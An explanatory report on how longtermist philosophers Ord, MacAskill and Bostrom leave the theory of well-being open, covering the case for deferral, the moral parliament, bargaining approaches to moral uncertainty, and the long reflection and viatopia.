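# How Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom leave the theory of well-being open

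## Why these writers do not choose a theory of well-being

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Three philosophers who worked in Oxford did much to shape it. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. Toby Ord, his colleague at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about such risks. William MacAskill, who helped found the effective altruism movement with Ord, wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

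Their case rests largely on the number of people who could live in the future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from the claim that this number is astronomical. They add that consequences matter no less because they come later, and conclude that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. None of these steps depends on what would make the future lives good. Explaining that requires a theory of well-being, an account of what is good in itself for the one whose life it is. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

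Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in the balance of good over bad conscious experience. The usual test is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), in which you float in a tank while electrodes give you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. If those experiences are better than the ones you would have outside, a hedonist must say that life in the tank is better for you, and many people cannot believe that.

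On the preference-satisfaction theory, well-being is getting what one wants, in some specified sense of wanting. The tank is an easy case for this theory, since most people want to write the novel, not just to feel as if they had. A harder case, which goes back to John Rawls, is someone whose strongest wish is to count blades of grass and who takes no pleasure in it.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in themselves, beyond their effect on experience. They can explain why the grass-counter is missing out. But it is hard to see how a contented hermit would benefit from gaining friends they neither want nor enjoy.

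### What Ord and MacAskill write about it

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines existential risks as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out. The opening pages describe what the potential is for only as flourishing at heights "unimaginable today" and a future of "astonishing value". The research group Convergence Analysis, which collected the definitions, quotes Ord as making "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Bostrom's 2012 definition refers to the potential for "desirable future development", but Convergence Analysis finds no explicit account of potential in his definitions either. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord discussed defining existential catastrophe by a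 loss of expected value instead, but that leaves "value" undefined.

When Ord does describe humanity's potential, the description includes something nearly everyone values. In a 2019 talk drawn from the book, Ord listed flourishing, beauty, achievement, just societies and profound discoveries. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure…*, says that almost all of this potential lies in the future "however you think about achievement", whether as well-being, knowledge, art or justice. The claim holds if the future is vastly longer than the past, since it would then contain most of nearly everything, including misery. Ord lists well-being as only one of four kinds of achievement, which also leaves open whether well-being is all that matters.

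Part of the motive was persuasion. After the 2019 talk, an interviewer asked Ord how far the project was an appeal that everyone could accept. Ord replied that he had looked for many ways people from different traditions could find the central idea compelling, but had kept to those he found compelling too. So the book gives five moral grounds for protecting humanity: the harm to people alive at the time, the lost future, our debt to the past, the virtues a civilisation ought to have, and our possible cosmic significance. A reader who cares most about the debt to the past can agree with Ord without holding any view about hedonism.

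MacAskill had to engage with theories of well-being more closely, because one chapter of *What We Owe the Future* asks whether the future will be good or bad, and the answer depends on the theory. He discussed this with the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), recorded a month before the book came out. He said that under hedonism a good future is "maybe quite fragile", because a civilisation might not care about consciousness, or its members might not be conscious at all. The outlook is better on a preference view, since future beings will probably have preferences and probably satisfy them.

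In the same conversation, MacAskill called the arguments for hedonism, as a theory of well-being and of what is good, "very strong", which falls short of endorsing it. He also said that utilitarianism, the view that the right act maximises total well-being, was the one he was most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms, but he declined to call himself a utilitarian. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, he has become troubled by a possible implication of such views, that the best future might consist of trillions of copies of whichever digital mind scores highest on a well-being measure.

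### The argument for deferral

Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom do not commit to one theory of well-being. They hedge across theories now, postpone the choice, or do both, and this report calls all of these deferral. None of them sets out the argument for deferral in numbered steps, but the steps can be found in their writings.

1. We are uncertain which theory is right, and earlier generations were confidently wrong on moral questions.
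2. Today the theories give similar advice.
3. They come apart once technology can design minds and lives.
4. A wrong choice could then become permanent.

MacAskill (2025) gives the fullest recent version of the argument that we should not commit now. The introduction to his essay series *Better Futures* calls commitment today to any particular vision of the future "a great mistake". The essay "No Easy Eutopia", which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, supplies most of the detail.

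As evidence of past error, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social hierarchy, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. Ord asks whether we are doing something similar now, and in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, he points to the billions of animals in the meat industry.

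This is a good reason for humility in general, but a weaker reason for uncertainty about well-being in particular. Slaveholders were wrong about whose lives count and what one may do to people, and they could have made those mistakes even with a correct theory of well-being. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more relevant example in a footnote, where they remark that many past societies would be aghast at the modern loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtue. Those were partly views about what a good life contains, and far fewer people hold them now. The plainest reason for uncertainty is that philosophers still disagree, and that each theory faces a hard case such as the tank, the grass-counter or the hermit.

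Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is a contingent fact about our world that different theories of well-being give similar advice. Most of the time we help people by giving them money, education or health, which are useful on any theory, and the objective goods people say they want mostly improve their experiences as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that this agreement should not reassure anyone, because the popular theories became popular by matching common intuitions about familiar cases, and theories that agree on those cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

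Wild animals are a large exception to the claim that theories of well-being give similar advice. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked MacAskill whether to assess animals by their experiences or their preferences, given that wild animals may live in terror and yet want to stay alive. "It makes a huge difference," MacAskill answered. He finds it very unclear whether wild lives are good on hedonism, but thinks the world looks a lot better on a preference view. So the claim holds for helping people at the margin, but not for most of the creatures that might have well-being. MacAskill asked for more research and was wary of paving over the jungle based on such a shaky evaluation.

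### Happiness machines

When a civilisation can design its own members, the exceptional case becomes the usual one. Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, with a future of rich lives that include striving, understanding, beauty and social connection. They also mention beings with all their preferences satisfied but little positive experience. The table's hedonist and objective-list verdicts on the two main futures come from the essay, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

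| Theory | Happiness machines | Rich lives, less bliss | Satisfied wants, little feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Close to ideal | A tremendous waste of resources | Worth little |
| Preference satisfaction | Depends on what the machines want | Good so far as people get what they want | Close to ideal |
| Objective list | Almost everything of value is missing | Close to ideal | Depends on which listed goods they have |

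Happiness machines are an awkward case for the preference theory because its verdict on them is unsettled. If the designers build the machines to want bliss and nothing else, every want is satisfied and the future scores very well. If the machines have no wants, there is nothing to satisfy, however pleasant they feel. The verdict therefore depends on a design decision that somebody has to make before there are any preferences to consult.

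That is also why letting everyone live as they like is not an easy solution. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude "easygoing liberalism". They take it seriously and describe the world it would favour, in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, and war and needless suffering are gone. They reply that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible. Since nobody there would complain, they would have no reason to look for the mistake.

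This is why the argument depends so heavily on permanence. Ord describes the loss of our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and such a future need not look like a disaster to anyone. Among the dystopias that people might want, he includes a world in which we replace ourselves with something we did not realise was much less valuable, "such as machines incapable of feeling", as quoted by Convergence Analysis. (A firm preference theorist might not agree that such machines are worth less if they have satisfied preferences, so the example is less neutral than the definition it illustrates.) Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two ways an error might become permanent. The first generation with the power to lock in its unreflective values might do so, and the first wave of space settlement might capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available.

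The argument works only if people in the future will be better placed to choose a theory of well-being, which is not among its four steps. Waiting gains nothing if those people will merely be different from people today.

### How much one mistake could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a single flaw can spoil an otherwise splendid future. They score each of *N* features of the future between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score makes the future's value low. In their example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

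If each score is drawn independently at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average score is 0.5 for any number of features *N*, but the expected product is 0.5 to the power *N*. With five features, the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. The product is only 0.034 for a future at the 75th percentile, but about 0.48 for one at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best feasible future here. Fewer than two futures in a hundred have a product even half as large as that.

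The result depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of one good makes up for the absence of another; if they were averaged instead, the expected value would be 0.5. The model also assumes that the scores are independent. If all five always rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society tends to get everything right, the expected product would be 1/6, about five times as high. The model excludes futures worse than nothing. It also leaves out the possibility that someone steers towards the best outcome, which the essay defers to the next one in the series.

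The factors that go into the product also depend on the theory of well-being that one is trying not to choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer happiness, autonomy and diversity as examples, and remark that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of ideal. A hedonist who cares only about the total of good experience would not count autonomy and diversity as factors. The model is best read as an illustration of how much value a mistake could lose if goods do depend on each other in this way, and it gives no independent evidence that they do.

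### Deferral is not pluralism

MacAskill distinguishes his uncertainty about morality from pluralism, the view that many things really are good. In Conversations with Tyler, he recommended spreading one's belief over several moral views and then looking for a compromise, and Cowen replied that this just is pluralism. MacAskill disagreed. He described a pluralist as someone who thinks there is one true moral view, which contains several competing sources of reasons, whereas he thinks that the truth might be quite simple and that we do not know what it is. When Cowen pressed the point, MacAskill granted that the two positions end up looking very similar in practice, and he later called his own view "meta pluralism".

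They were talking about moral reasons in general, but the distinction also applies to well-being. A pluralist who counts both happiness and knowledge as goods has chosen a theory, and thinks the happiness machines have one real good and lack another. Someone who defers the choice thinks the machines may lack almost everything that matters, or nothing at all. Given a decisive argument for hedonism, that person would stop counting knowledge entirely, whereas the pluralist would have to admit to having been wrong.

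These writers' position is even further from relativism. If every theory of well-being were correct for those who hold it, nobody could hold the wrong one, and there would be no reason to wait. But deferring the choice does not require objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that someone who doubts such facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. They could still be wrong, because their current preferences may differ from those. Deferring the choice also does not imply indifference. MacAskill favours one theory, and the argument for deferral depends on the choice mattering enormously.

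Hedging and postponing are separate policies. Hedging is a way to act now: give each theory weight according to one's credence in it, meaning the probability one assigns to its being true, and look for an option that does tolerably well across them. One procedure for this is the moral parliament, in which imagined delegates bargain on behalf of the theories. Postponing is a plan for who answers the question and when. Ord's long reflection and MacAskill's viatopia, two proposals for getting society into a good position to decide, are both based on it. A person could hedge without expecting anyone ever to settle the question, or could leave the final answer to later generations and act as a hedonist in the meantime.

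Suppose engineers could soon make millions of digital minds. If they hedged between theories of well-being, they might design minds with pleasant experiences, desires they can satisfy, and some knowledge and company, though less bliss than a hedonist would choose. Engineers who instead postponed the choice of theory would have a reason not to make the minds yet, but no design for them.

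## Deciding under moral uncertainty: the moral parliament and its rivals

Engineers who hedge between theories of well-being need a rule that turns their credences into a choice. The simplest, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory they find most probable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject it, partly because its answer depends on how finely one divides the theories. In their example, Sophie gives 60 per cent credence to utilitarianism and 40 per cent to a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives them 30 per cent each. Both versions still favour killing, but the view that forbids it is now her most probable theory, so under the rule she should not kill.

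The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In another of their cases, Susan must choose a medicine and is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One option is fine if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and his co-authors think she should take the third option, although she is certain it is wrong.

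Their own default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. To get its expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. The rule covers parts of moral theories as well as whole theories, so it can be used for theories of well-being.

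MacAskill and colleagues argue for the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximising expected value is the standard approach. They answer the objection that moral truths are not matters of chance by replying that mathematical truths are not either. Someone who has never worked out the 1000th digit of π, they argue, should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, are less convinced by the analogy because casino outcomes can all be measured in dollars, while moral theories may have no common scale. They consider this a reason to look at alternatives but do not call it fatal.

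### How the parliament works

Bostrom suggested the main alternative in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post, described it as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed to get things roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, gave the first formal account. (Ord is therefore a co-author of the main defences of both methods, published a year apart.)

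The moral parliament is an imaginary assembly of 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. A theory with 30 per cent credence gets 30 delegates, who care only about what that theory values. Before voting, all the delegates bargain. They can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Then each casts one vote.

The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates knew this, a bloc of 51 could ignore the other 49. But the bloc has a reason to make concessions even to five delegates if it believes that their votes would give a terrible option a 5 per cent chance of winning. Choosing the option with the most votes avoids the risk that a lottery would pick one almost nobody supported.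 Newberry and Ord point out that real politicians would soon see through this trick, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not.

Bostrom imagines a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, who might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. In the moral parliament, the utilitarian delegates give up their influence over everything else to win on the issue they care about most.

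### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. The engineers are choosing between four designs for digital minds. The minds could have constant bliss, have all their wishes granted, live striving lives full of knowledge and achievement, or live mixed lives with a good amount of everything. The engineers' credences are 0.40 in hedonism, 0.35 in the preference theory and 0.25 in the objective list theory.

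| Design | Hedonism (0.40) | Preference satisfaction (0.35) | Objective list (0.25) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Granted wishes | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.45 |
| Striving lives | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4.35 |
| Mixed lives | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

My Favourite Theory ranks bliss first, but it would rank granted wishes first if the engineers split hedonism into two versions with a credence of 0.20 each. Expected choiceworthiness ranks mixed lives first.

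In the parliament, the hedonists have 40 delegates, the preference theorists 35 and the list theorists 25. If they make no deals, each delegation votes for its favourite and expects a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of bliss, 35 per cent of granted wishes and 25 per cent of striving lives. The hedonists value that lottery at 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.55, the preference theorists at 5.05 and the list theorists at 3.95. Mixed lives are nobody's first choice, but all three delegations value them at 7, so they accept a deal to vote for them.

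The deal has to be binding. If the hedonists promised to vote for mixed lives and then voted for bliss, they would expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 7 = 8.2, which is better than 7. The other delegations would gain by cheating too, and if everyone cheated, the result would be the lottery again. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If each theory has a representative who spends half of her savings, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would have preferred to spend everything on bed nets against malaria. Newberry and Ord let their delegates make deals, but do not say what makes them keep their word.

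The expected scores in the table assume that a point on the hedonist scale is worth as much as a point on the other scales. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how much is at stake on one theory compared with another, and the theories provide no basis for it. If we multiply all the hedonist scores by 100, hedonists still rank the designs in the same order, with the same relative gaps between them, but the expected score of bliss becomes 400.95 and that of mixed lives 284.2. A factor of 3 would be enough for bliss to win. The parliament's decision does not change, because the hedonist delegates now compare a lottery worth 555 with mixed lives worth 700, and still take the deal.

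Fanaticism is the extreme version of this problem, in which a theory that one hardly believes determines every choice because its stakes are so high. If the engineers had only 1 per cent credence in hedonism, 59 per cent in the preference theory and 40 per cent in the objective list theory, bliss would still have the highest expected score once we multiplied the hedonist scores by 180. In the parliament, hedonism would have one delegate in 100, however large the numbers on its scale. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing the smallest insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. That theory might determine most of what someone did even if they gave it very little credence.

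The parliament works well here because the engineers have a good compromise, which Newberry and Ord define as an option that leaves all parties almost as happy as getting their own way. Now suppose that mixed lives score only 3 on every theory. All three delegations expect more than 3 from the lottery, so nobody accepts the deal, and bliss wins with 40 votes out of 100. The other 60 delegates think bliss is the worst of the four designs, and would have united behind granted wishes and beaten the hedonists 60 to 40 if they had known that the option with the most votes would win. The false belief in a lottery protects minorities when there is a good compromise, but in this second case it stops a majority from uniting against its least favourite option.

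Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. No weighting of the theories gives the compromise the highest average, since A or B always averages at least 5.5. But if the theories have equal credence, delegates would expect 5.5 from a lottery between A and B, so they would reject the compromise too. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord favor, the parliament's advantage is with compromises that every delegate prefers to the lottery, like the original mixed lives. It can choose these without anyone having to fix a common scale.

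### Problems its authors admit

The parliament can go round in circles. Newberry and Ord give three theories equal credence and let them rank three options.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. So the parliament's choice depends on which pair is available, and no option is best overall.

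A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give a clear example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, though they use a different bargaining method. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, the first choice matters a little and the second matters a lot, while under common-sense morality the reverse is true.

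If Jenny considers the choices separately, the method requires a coin toss for each. She then has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving to the homeless, a combination that scores −9 on both theories. If she considers the choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, which scores +9 on both.

Combining decisions therefore helps, and Newberry and Ord say that the problem disappears if the parliament meets only once and settles every choice of a person's life. But nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend the common-sense approach of convening it when the moral stakes are substantial and the options fairly clear. That is reasonable advice, but the result still depends partly on how the decisions are divided up.

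The defect may be hard to avoid. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following one's favourite theory can also lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory one has any credence in. The argument extends to several other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's work on uncertainty about facts, which suggests that every method must be fanatical, excessively timid or inconsistent across choices. They say that avoiding fanaticism almost requires inconsistency, and acknowledge that problems like these push people back towards expected choiceworthiness.

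Newberry and Ord also admit that the parliament is underspecified. Political theorists do not agree on the best voting system, and different rules can produce very different parliaments. If the largest party has absolute power, the result is My Favourite Theory. If the delegates score every option honestly, are not allowed to bargain, and choose the option with the highest total, the result is expected choiceworthiness. The parliament is better thought of as a family of methods, and Newberry and Ord prefer their own version only tentatively.

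### Replacing the metaphor with bargaining theory

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea more precise by replacing the vote with a negotiation between the theories. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result from economics, which requires a disagreement point, or what each party gets if talks fail. For each option, they take each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of one's credence in that theory, and multiply the results. They then select the option with the highest product.

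Suppose that, in the engineers' case, failed talks would give each theory its lowest score in the original table: 2 for hedonism, 2 for the preference theory and 1 for the objective list theory. Mixed lives then score 5^0.40 × 5^0.35 × 6^0.25, or about 5.2. Granted wishes score about 2.5. Bliss and striving lives score 0, because each leaves at least one theory with no gain. If we multiply the hedonist scale by 100, every product goes up by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so the method needs no intertheoretic comparisons.

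Like the parliament, the bargaining method tends to favour good compromises. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. Bargaining chooses the compromise whenever one's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. But an average of the scores, weighted by credence, chooses it over the same range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining behaves much like a version of expected choiceworthiness that puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores.

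The two methods give different answers about dividing money. James has a fixed budget for charity and does not know how to weigh human poverty against animal suffering. Many people in this position want to split the money, and bargaining can justify that even when the last dollar to each cause does as much good as the first. But bargaining equally supports tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would accept the coin toss, so bargaining does not really capture what attracts them to splitting.

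Bargaining only partly protects against fanaticism. In one example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but learns that there are about 10^19 of them and devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Bargaining usually avoids this result, because a theory with little credence has little bargaining power. The result can still occur if the more probable theory would lose far more from a failure to agree, which weakens its bargaining position. Whether this happens depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if negotiations fail, and because the negotiators are imaginary, there is no fact about what that outcome would be.

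The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of expected choiceworthiness. The published article (2024) calls it an open question which is better.

### How the scale can decide the answer

If someone does use expected choiceworthiness, the choice of scale can matter more than the credences. Moorhouse and MacAskill show this in "No Easy Eutopia" with three utilitarian views that disagree about how value adds up. The first sets no limit on how good or bad things can get, the second limits only how good they can get, and the third limits both. The paper's "common-sense utopia" is a world of happy, free people confined to our solar system.

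| Outcome | No limits | Upper limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

With equal credence in each view, common-sense utopia is worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53, which makes it about as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every view, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill call "entirely arbitrary". If the gap were a thousand times larger on the view without limits, common-sense utopia would be worth less than 0.002 of the best future.

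They then compare two policies. The safety-focused policy gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The upside-focused policy gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. If we count the near-best future as the best and dystopia as the worst, the safety-focused policy is worth 0.53 on the table's scale and the upside-focused policy is worth about −333, far worse than extinction.

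Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to make suffering equally bad, so one can match them on the worst future. The two views with an upper limit seem to let things get equally good, so one can match them on the best future. In the table's numbers, this means multiplying the first column by 10,000. The safety-focused policy is then worth about 167 and the upside-focused policy about 1,667, so the ranking reverses. Equalising the variance of the scores instead makes the policies nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

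The original scale is the easiest to criticise. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the original scale, someone who learned this should have given the view without limits less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects had not changed in size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd. They think the more plausible scales give the view without limits more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction, but they are reluctant to draw strong conclusions. MacAskill argues more generally in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that practical conclusions do not follow straightforwardly from moral uncertainty, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories.

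A parliament could choose between these policies without a scale. Both views with an upper limit favour the safety-focused policy and the view without one favours the other policy, so safety wins by two votes to one. No compromise is available, and if this is the only decision, the losing delegates have nothing to trade. They would lose by the same margin whether the stakes on their view were slightly higher than on the others or a million times higher.

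## The long reflection and whether it could settle the question

A moral parliament helps people act while they are unsure about well-being, but it does not show them which theory is right. Ord's plan for finding out is the long reflection, the second of three phases in the strategy he proposes for humanity in *The Precipice*. In the first phase, humanity reaches existential security, which the book describes as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). In the second, people work out which future to aim for. In the third, they build that future and so achieve humanity's potential.

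The order makes sense given Ord's estimates. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put existential risk this century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years of discussion.

Delay itself would lose us very little. Galaxies move out of our reach every year, but Ord puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion of our potential. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would lose one part in five million. An extra one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year would bring an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the annual loss from receding galaxies.

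### What people would decide, and who they are

Ord wants the long reflection to end in "a final answer" about which kind of future is best. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes the passage where he explains what that could mean. It might be the true answer, if moral questions have one. Otherwise, it would be the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence is impossible, Ord would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views, and in an endnote he discusses deals that divide the galaxies between different worldviews. This conciliation would resemble the moral parliament, but with real delegates. So on Ord's account, the long reflection might end without settling on any theory of well-being.

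Ord gave examples of questions for the long reflection in an interview with Andy Fitch. How should we govern a growing number of planets? Should all humans keep certain qualities in common, or may they change in different directions over millions of years? Do separate civilisations need a constitution to stop them destroying each other? The second question would be hard to answer without a theory of well-being, because we would need to know whether the changed people would be better off.

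Philosophers could not do this alone. Human Progress' *Heinlein’s Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery* quotes Ord as calling for "mature theories" to compare what our descendants might accomplish, and for science, engineering, economics and political theory to work out which futures are feasible.

Ord is less definite about who decides. He described the long reflection to Fitch as a public conversation that anyone could join, while others carried on with their own projects. In the book he compares the period to the Renaissance. *Reading List Preview* points out that most people alive at the time had no part in the Renaissance, and raises the concern that participants in the reflection will dismiss everyone who disagrees as insufficiently reflective.

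Arden Koehler, one of the 80,000 Hours interviewers, asked whether the long reflection would just look like politics. Ord replied that he was describing what humanity would do if it could act as a single coordinated agent, and that in practice there would be fights. He thinks we need a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and that current political discourse falls far short of this.

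Ord guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on the long reflection before making major irreversible changes. The wiki entry *Long reflection* cites longer estimates of perhaps tens of thousands of years, from a research agenda, and perhaps a million, which MacAskill suggested in a 2018 interview. Ordinary life would continue and only irreversible projects would have to wait, though somebody would have to enforce the delay.

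### From the long reflection to viatopia

In the chapter of *What We Owe the Future* on value lock-in, MacAskill discusses what kind of values people might make permanent. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he contrasts narrow-minded, unreflective values with "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" ones. If lock-in is going to happen, MacAskill wants the exploratory values to win, but he thinks removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better.

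A reviewer in Prospect uses the term "meta-values" for broad dispositions, such as reason, reflection and empathy, that help a society improve its morality whatever its current views on politics, sex or religion. A society could have these dispositions without ever declaring the inquiry finished, whereas Ord's long reflection is a stage that leads to another.

MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia*, an essay published in January 2026 by Forethought, the research group he works for, he defines it as a halfway stage for society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future is, much as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see the point of a good education. He says the long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia would look like, and that there could be others.

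MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and aiming for it. Past generations were confident about their utopias, many of which now look dystopian. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it doesn't easily settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

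MacAskill's provisional list of conditions starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society include material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
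- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time in collective deliberation.
- Decision-making processes help people realise what they value.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

A hedonist and an objective list theorist could both want nearly everything on this list, so MacAskill can recommend it without choosing between them. But achieving everything on the list would not be enough to meet his definition. A society could be rich, peaceful and full of excellent debate and still not be on track for a near-best future if the debates never converge or nobody acts on the results.

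### Why agreement today is weak evidence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it. The long reflection needs people who would change what they promote if they learned that something else would be better. Someone who helps the poor simply because they care about the poor would carry on even after learning this.

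People already agree about a lot, which is one reason for optimism. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But shared support for such useful goods may not last, for the same reason that theories of well-being recommend increasingly different things as technology advances.

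People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who start from the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

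Past moral progress does not help much either. We judge it by modern values, so history naturally appears to have moved in the right direction. Several great reforms also happened because the victims could protest. Chickens cannot protest, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future designers could make digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. Asking these minds how they feel would not settle whether their lives were good, because a hedonist and an objective list theorist would draw different conclusions from the same cheerful answer.

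### What superintelligent advice could add

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help a great deal with reflection. It could correct factual mistakes and point out errors in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. A person might run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. If most moral disagreement comes from mistakes of fact or reasoning, people might end up agreeing.

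Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview, and want to know how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Someone with a fixed religious or environmentalist outlook could use a superintelligent adviser in the same way. People might also choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, which would give their views another way to diverge.

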